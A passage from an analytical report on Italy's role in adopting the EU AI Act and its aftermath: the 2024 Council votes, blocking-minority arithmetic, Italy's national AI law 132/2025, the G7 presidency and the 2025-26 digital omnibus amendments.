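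France followed, "with strict conditions". Agence Europe reports two concessions: regular updates of the systemic-risk threshold, and a mention of business secrecy in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law. The French economy ministry said it was satisfied "because we have been heard". But in its statement the Commission set no timetable for updating the threshold, and said only that it would take into account how fast the performance of models is changing. It also promised a template for the summary of training content, to balance trade secrets against the interests of copyright holders. France had mostly won assurances about how the Commission would apply the law, while the duties themselves stayed in place. Italy would benefit from these assurances like every other member state, though it had not fought for them in public.

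### The vote, and what Italy put on record

The ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February. The Council of the EU's *Summary record* (2024) of that meeting lists statements by Austria, Slovakia and the Commission, but none by Italy. Parliament approved the law on 13 March, and ministers adopted it on 21 May, again unanimously, as Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024) reports.

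Italy attached no statement in May either. The Council of the EU's *Progetto di regolamento del Parlamento europeo e del Consiglio* (2024) contains statements only by France and Austria. France used its statement to hold the Commission to its February promises and to ask again for flexible rules on which models count as systemic. Italy twice passed up the chance to record a reservation, which shows that it did not want a formal dispute. Its silence does not show that it was content, since Germany also attached no statement on either occasion.

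Butti celebrated the February vote as a "historic moment for the EU" and praised "the decisive contribution of Italy and the Meloni government", Briganti reported for ANSA. He said the aim had been for all applications, "including cutting-edge generative models", to operate under simple and rigorous rules. That is hard to reconcile with the joint paper, which had asked for generative models to operate under codes of conduct. A possible defence is that he was talking about applications, which the joint paper did want to regulate, but he did not offer that explanation. At an event later that year, he said that the Italian government very much shared the law's vision, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

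### Could Italy have blocked the law?

For 2024, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023) gives Germany 18.72% of the EU's population, France 15.11%, Italy 13.25%, Poland 8.37%, Hungary 2.13% and Finland 1.24%. Against the blocking minority of four states and more than 35%, the possible groups compare as follows:

| States voting against | Number | Share of population | Enough to block? |
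|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, France, Germany | 3 | 47.08% | No, one state short |
| The six states of December | 6 | 58.82% | Yes |
| The same six without Germany | 5 | 40.10% | Yes |
| The same six without Germany and Italy | 4 | 26.85% | No |

On these figures, Italy was the pivotal state after 30 January. The December group would still have been large enough to block the law after Germany left, but not if Italy left too.

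But the calculation assumes that Poland, Hungary and Finland would have voted against the law, and they are only known to have asked to read it. The four governments that IAPP named as reluctant in January are a more realistic group. France, Germany, Italy and Austria together had 49.10%, which was enough to block the law. Without Germany, the other three had only 30.38% and were also one state short. Adding Slovakia, which attached a statement to the February vote, would have brought them to four states and 31.59%, still not enough. Without Germany, France and Italy would have needed Poland and one more country, or a larger number of smaller countries.

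Such a group would also have struggled to agree on how to change the text after voting it down. Austria thought the exceptions for police were too broad, while France had campaigned for them. Germany's decision therefore probably ended any real chance of blocking the law, even though the December group could still have done so in theory.

### Why Italy voted yes

The official Italian statements celebrate the result but do not explain why Italy changed its position. Among reporters, only Bertuzzi offers an explanation specific to Italy. He writes that Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and wanted to "avoid drama" while it held the G7 presidency, but he cites no Italian source for either reason.

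Italy's lack of a start-up helps to explain why its opposition was weak. France had a company that might suffer under the new rules and kept fighting until the last week, whereas Italy would have been using its influence largely for other countries' developers. But the lack of a start-up cannot by itself explain why Italy changed its position, because Italy also lacked one in November, when it signed.

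The G7 explanation fits the calendar better. Italy's presidency began in January 2024, and Giorgia Meloni had made AI one of its main subjects. In November she had warned that AI threatened skilled jobs and could impoverish the middle class, as globalisation had done. Butti had told the newspaper Milano Finanza that regulating AI was a challenge "no country will be able to face alone", according to Decode39. A government about to ask other countries for common rules would have looked odd if it had helped block Europe's. But G7 presidencies rotate on a known schedule, so Meloni's government was already preparing for this one when it signed the joint paper. The G7's code for AI developers was also voluntary, so hosting the group did not commit Italy to binding rules. Still, the presidency gave Italy a good reason to avoid a public quarrel in early 2024, which is all Bertuzzi claims.

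Police powers may also help explain why Italy accepted binding rules, and its position on them is unusually well documented. Maggiore and colleagues analysed more than 100 documents from Coreper meetings and found that Italy had backed France's demand to exclude national security from the law. In late November 2023, within days of the joint paper, Italy also joined France and five other states in pushing for a longer list of crimes that would justify real-time facial recognition in public places. Italy got the exclusion and part of what it wanted on facial recognition. The final list has 16 crimes, while several states had asked for dozens more. Police normally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority, but in urgent cases they can request it up to 24 hours afterwards.

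Reopening the deal would have put these gains at risk, because Parliament had accepted them reluctantly. This risk seems to have mattered in France, since Bertuzzi reports that the interior ministry was satisfied with the police exceptions and opposed the economy ministry's hard line. Nobody has reported a similar argument inside the Italian government, which did not answer questions from Maggiore and colleagues. There is also no evidence that Italy traded its position on models for police powers.

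Domestic pressure is the explanation with the least evidence. Researchers and campaigners had urged the government to change course in November, and Butti's "simple and rigorous" rules sound like the "lean but certain" ones that the scientists had requested. But the Rome communiqué of 30 October had called for simple and predictable regulation before any of the open letters, and Italy was still holding back in mid-December. The Camera dei deputati dossier mentions that the Italian parliament wanted more attention to ethics, but in connection with assessments of AI's effects on fundamental rights, not with foundation models.

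The remaining explanation is that Italy had fewer options by February. In November it could ask for codes of conduct with little risk, because the negotiations were still open. By February it had to choose between the agreed text and a new round with Parliament a few months before the European elections, with a real danger that the law would not pass before them. Belgium had closed the text and Germany had dropped its opposition, so a refusal would probably only have left Italy outvoted alongside France. France, which had far more at stake, gave up its own opposition in the same week. This is the best-supported explanation because the dates and the procedure are well documented, although their effect on Rome's decision remains an inference.

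## What followed: the model rules in force, Italy's own AI law and later negotiations

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the duties for developers of foundation models, or general-purpose AI models, began on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not fine those developers until 2 August 2026, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Democrazia, innovazione e legge sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a dossier that parliamentary staff compiled for a meeting of national and European legislators. Both dates come from the text that Italy approved in February 2024, so they are directly linked to its vote. Italy's national AI law is partly linked to that vote, and most of what Italy did on AI in the G7 and in Brussels has no clear link to it.

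### A year without fines

Between August 2025 and August 2026, developers had legal duties but faced no fines. The Commission also had no formal means of investigating them, because its powers to demand documents and evaluate models did not apply until the general date of application in August 2026. In both respects, the year looks rather like the observation period in the joint paper.

But the joint paper left the length of its observation period and any sanctions to be decided later, whereas the AI Act set the end date and the fines in advance. If the company in Milan had released its model in October 2025 without the test results in its documentation, it would have been in breach from the first day. If it still had not supplied them in August 2026, it would have risked a fine without any new legislation.

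Developers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This two-year grace period covers the models that negotiators were arguing about in 2023, such as GPT-4.

By early December 2026 the Commission had held its power to fine for four months. A company under investigation has the right to see the case against it and reply, and that alone can take more than four months. A lack of fines in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of how strictly the Commission intends to enforce the rules.

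### The code of practice

The AI Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, and the dispute of 2023 resumed over its drafts. The Commission's AI Office organised four working groups under independent experts, with almost a thousand participants. In March 2025 a group of MEPs who had negotiated the law, among them Brando Benifei, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, expressing "grave concern". According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they complained that the drafts made it "entirely voluntary" to assess and reduce various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They urged her to reject the code if necessary rather than accept one that failed to protect society from such risks.

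The MEPs overstated their case when they accused the drafters of rewriting what the legislators had agreed, because a code cannot repeal a legal duty. But their worry was reasonable. Following the code counts towards compliance, so in practice a developer can skip whatever the code makes optional. Benifei's objection to the joint paper also applied here in a milder form, because developers helped write the standard by which the Commission would judge them.

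The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. The signatories include at least three Italian companies: Almawave, Fastweb and Domyn (formerly iGenius). Two of the companies behind the Italian models of 2023 and 2024 have therefore signed a code backed by binding rules. This doesn't mean they wanted such rules, since signing was probably the easiest way to show compliance once the duties existed.

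### Italy's own AI law

Meloni's government approved a national AI bill on 23 April 2024, less than three months after the ambassadors' vote. It reached the Senate on 20 May, the day before EU ministers adopted the AI Act. Part of the bill was needed because the AI Act requires every member state to name authorities to supervise AI systems. But an EU regulation applies directly, without a national law repeating it, and most of the bill was the government's own choice.

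Parts of the bill were stricter than the AI Act. Article 23 would have required anyone broadcasting or streaming content that AI had created or altered, even in part, to say so clearly at the beginning and the end. Video platforms would have had to give users a way to flag such content. Article 5 would have steered public bodies towards AI suppliers that kept "critical" data in data centres on Italian territory.

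Governments must notify the Commission of draft technical rules that could obstruct the single market, and wait at least three months before adopting them. On 4 November 2024 the Commission replied to Italy with a detailed opinion, a formal warning that a draft may conflict with EU law. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, established from the record of a sitting of the Italian Chamber of Deputies that the opinion concerned these two provisions.

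Camilla Burelli, who teaches EU law in Milan, also explains where the bill conflicted with EU law. The AI Act already sets rules for marking AI-generated content, and the bill either added to them, which lawyers call gold-plating, or duplicated them. Duplication can also be unlawful, because people may mistake a European rule for a national one. The bill's preference for Italian data centres disadvantaged those in other member states. Burelli also raises objections that were not in the Commission's opinion, including to the bill's broad definition of an "AI model" and its limits on AI in courts. She argues that EU law leaves no room for stricter national rules. This is less certain than it appears, as she partly concedes, because the AI Act is a regulation but still leaves member states discretion on several points.

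Parliament passed the final version, Law 132 of 2025, on 17 September 2025, and it took effect on 10 October. It differs from the bill as follows:

| Subject | Government's bill, 2024 | Law 132/2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content | Notices at the beginning and end; a flagging tool on video platforms | No such duties |
| Public purchasing | Preference for suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italy | Preference for suppliers that keep "strategic" data in Italy |
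| Definition of an AI model | Italy's own, broader than the EU's | The AI Act's |
| Relation to EU law | A general duty to respect EU law | Courts and authorities must interpret the law in line with the AI Act |
| Courts | AI for organising work and for legal research | Judges keep every decision on law, facts and evidence |

The Commission thus got what it wanted on labelling. The title of the law's fourth chapter still mentions the protection of users, a remnant of the old rule, although the chapter's only article is about copyright. Italy changed the wording on data centres but kept the preference.

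The part of the law most relevant to the dispute over models is a clause in Article 3, under which the law creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems or general-purpose AI models. A government that had opposed binding EU rules for models in 2023 was unlikely to want additional Italian ones. But the clause also fits the Commission's objections to member states adding requirements to EU law, so it is weak evidence of the government's views on models in particular.

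Elsewhere the law goes further than the AI Act. Doctors must tell patients when they use AI and must make the final decision themselves. Lawyers and other professionals may use AI only to support their own work, and must inform their clients. The law also requires a national AI strategy, which the AI Act does not, and sets up an observatory on AI at work and a national AI platform for health services. It allows CDP Venture Capital, a state-backed fund manager, to invest up to €1 billion in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum technology and telecoms.

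These additions are hard to reconcile with the promise of no new obligations. The parliamentary staff do so by describing the law as a national framework that accompanies the AI Act and covers matters the Act leaves to member states. Burelli (2026), in *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*, is more sceptical, pointing out that the law repeats several of the AI Act's aims, which could lead people to overlook the European source of their rights. In 1973 the EU's Court of Justice criticised Italy for reproducing European regulations in national law and so creating doubt about their legal nature. The risk seems smaller this time because the law expressly refers readers to the AI Act, but Burelli is right that much of the Italian law's first article adds nothing.

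Two government agencies enforce the rules on AI systems. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) approves and monitors the bodies that certify systems, while the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) carries out inspections, imposes penalties and acts as Italy's contact point for the EU. The Bank of Italy and the regulators for securities and insurance keep their role in finance. The AI Act leaves supervision of general-purpose AI models to the Commission, not to any of these national authorities.

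Much of the law depends on decrees that the government had not started or was still writing when the parliamentary dossier appeared in December 2025. Parliament gave the government 12 months from October 2025 to adapt Italian law to the AI Act and to regulate the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI. The second task is closest to the subject of the joint paper because it concerns the work of model developers. The clause in Article 3 should keep such a decree from adding to developers' duties under the AI Act.

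### The G7 and Meudon

Italy's G7 presidency produced its first results on AI at a meeting of technology ministers on 14 and 15 March 2024, which began the day after the European Parliament's final vote on the AI Act. Adolfo Urso chaired the first day in Verona and Alessio Butti the second in Trento. The ministers agreed on the goal of safe and trustworthy AI but recognised that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members", as AFP's *G7 nations want 'trustworthy' AI but say rules can vary* (2024) reported.

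This was probably a compromise to secure a common text rather than a return to the self-regulation backed in the joint paper. Britain's technology minister, Michelle Donelan, told *La Repubblica* that her country's approach differed from the EU's, and the United States had no general federal AI law. Marconi (2025), in *AI Governance and Geopolitical Challenges*, contrasts the American preference for guidelines and sector-specific rules with the EU's single law. No chair could have persuaded those governments to endorse the AI Act's model, whatever Italy preferred at home.

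The presidency's practical plans were modest. According to *G7* (2024), by Italy's Department for Digital Transformation, Italy would prepare a toolkit for AI in the public sector and a collection of examples of digital public services. It would also develop ways to monitor how companies applied the G7's voluntary code of conduct of October 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting system for that code in February 2025. Critics of the joint paper had asked who would monitor its codes, and Italy was now helping to work out how to monitor the G7 code. But Japan had begun this process in 2023, and Italy would have inherited it however it voted in Brussels.

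In April 2024 Urso met Bruno Le Maire and Robert Habeck again in Meudon, near Paris. Their joint statement (Italian Embassy in Paris, *Missione del Ministro delle Imprese e del Made in Italy, Sen. Urso*, 2024) has the same tone as the one from Rome. The ministers wanted to cut companies' reporting duties "way beyond the Commission target of 25 %" and to find unnecessary bureaucracy through "reality checks". They also wanted more European funding for AI, "from chips to computing capacity and large models".

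They did not ask for any change to the AI Act or its rules for models. The text was already agreed and only the ministers' formal vote remained, so asking would have been pointless, and their silence doesn't prove that they had changed their minds. After losing the dispute over models, the three governments could still agree on less paperwork and more funding.

The ministers' requests at Meudon included a new category of company, the "small mid-cap" with 250 to 500 employees, that would get some of the exemptions reserved for smaller firms. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending several of the AI Act's concessions for small firms to small mid-caps. The three governments were not alone in wanting this, so the Meudon meeting may have had little influence on the proposal.

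### The digital omnibus

That proposal was part of the "digital omnibus on AI", a bill to amend the AI Act, which the Commission presented on 19 November 2025, two years after the joint paper. The bill was a response to practical problems. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) lists delays in naming national authorities and in publishing the technical standards that companies need to comply with the high-risk rules.

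The Commission wanted those rules to apply once it had confirmed that the standards and guidance were available, with a final deadline in case they were late. Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, replaced this mechanism with fixed dates. Italy's views on that version appear in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects comments from 21 governments. These comments are a better guide to Italy's position than press statements because officials wrote them for other governments, not the public.

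Italy kept the fixed dates in its own redraft, which gave companies certainty as well as the longest delay possible under the Commission's plan. It then asked for a further postponement, to 2 December 2027, for regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision. Italy argued that authorities could not give useful guidance before the standards existed, and that sandboxes set up too early might not match the EU's detailed rules. The argument is sensible, but the delay would also relieve the Italian state at least as much as Italian companies, because Law 132 makes AgID and ACN jointly responsible for Italy's sandboxes. The Council adopted the same date in its negotiating position, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), though this does not show that Italy was responsible.

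On registration, Italy wanted stricter rules than the Cypriot presidency. A company whose system falls into a high-risk area, such as recruitment, can decide that the system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow task. The AI Act requires the company to register that decision in an EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this duty. Cyprus restored it but dropped the requirement to give the company's reasons and the countries where it offers the system.

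Italy objected that the summary of reasons was "of crucial importance" to the authorities, which would otherwise find it hard to judge whether a company had used the exception properly and which cases to examine first. It was willing to give up the list of countries, but only for systems outside the high-risk category. Italy still accepted self-assessment by companies, which it had supported in the earlier negotiations, but wanted them to explain their assessments.

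France, Germany and Italy, which had taken a joint position in 2023, no longer agreed on this question. Germany also wanted to keep registration, while France asked for a return to the Commission's lighter proposal and described documentation for such systems as a needless burden. Germany was more sympathetic to industry on another point. It wanted companies that met similar requirements under product-safety laws to count as complying with the AI Act, and Spain supported the idea with conditions. Italy's comments on the high-risk rules contain no such request.

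Models played only a small part in the talks. The Commission proposed giving up its power to make a code of practice for models generally valid across the EU. France wanted to keep this and similar powers, because national governments have a say in how the Commission uses them. Germany asked for an assurance that researchers would not take on a commercial developer's duties by publishing open-source models. Italy proposed no change on either point. In its comments on the recitals and the high-risk rules, it sought relief for AI systems and the authorities supervising them, but not for model developers.

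Italy's parliament did not try to block the Digital Omnibus package either. According to MediaLaws' *Italian Parliament's Observations on the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, a committee of the Camera dei deputati found no conflict with subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do so well enough themselves, but attached observations on the content.

### How the talks ended

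Coreper agreed on a negotiating position on 13 March 2026. The second trilogue, on 28 April, ended without a deal, mainly because Parliament wanted some or all of the product laws covering goods such as machinery to take precedence over the AI Act's high-risk regime. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records "near unanimous opposition" among governments but does not name the exceptions. The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026), and Coreper confirmed it on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The title of the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* shows that the final text also amends the EU's Machinery Regulation, so Parliament probably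 obtained at least a concession on machines.

The delay for high-risk systems is the change with the greatest practical effect, in the view of the law firm behind Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The new dates are the ones that Italy had accepted in February:

| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
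| Fines for model developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators also banned AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, according to the consultancy iason. Spain had called this ban a red line in the February comments, and France had proposed a similar one.

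Under the AI Act as amended by the omnibus, the rules for models apply before most of the rules for high-risk applications, which is almost the opposite of what Italy, France and Germany wanted in 2023. At the end of 2026, the company in Milan has to document any new model it releases, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't. The firm in Bari can sell its CV tool for another year without meeting the high-risk duties. If it puts the tool on the market before December 2027 and never significantly changes the design, it may not have to meet them afterwards either.
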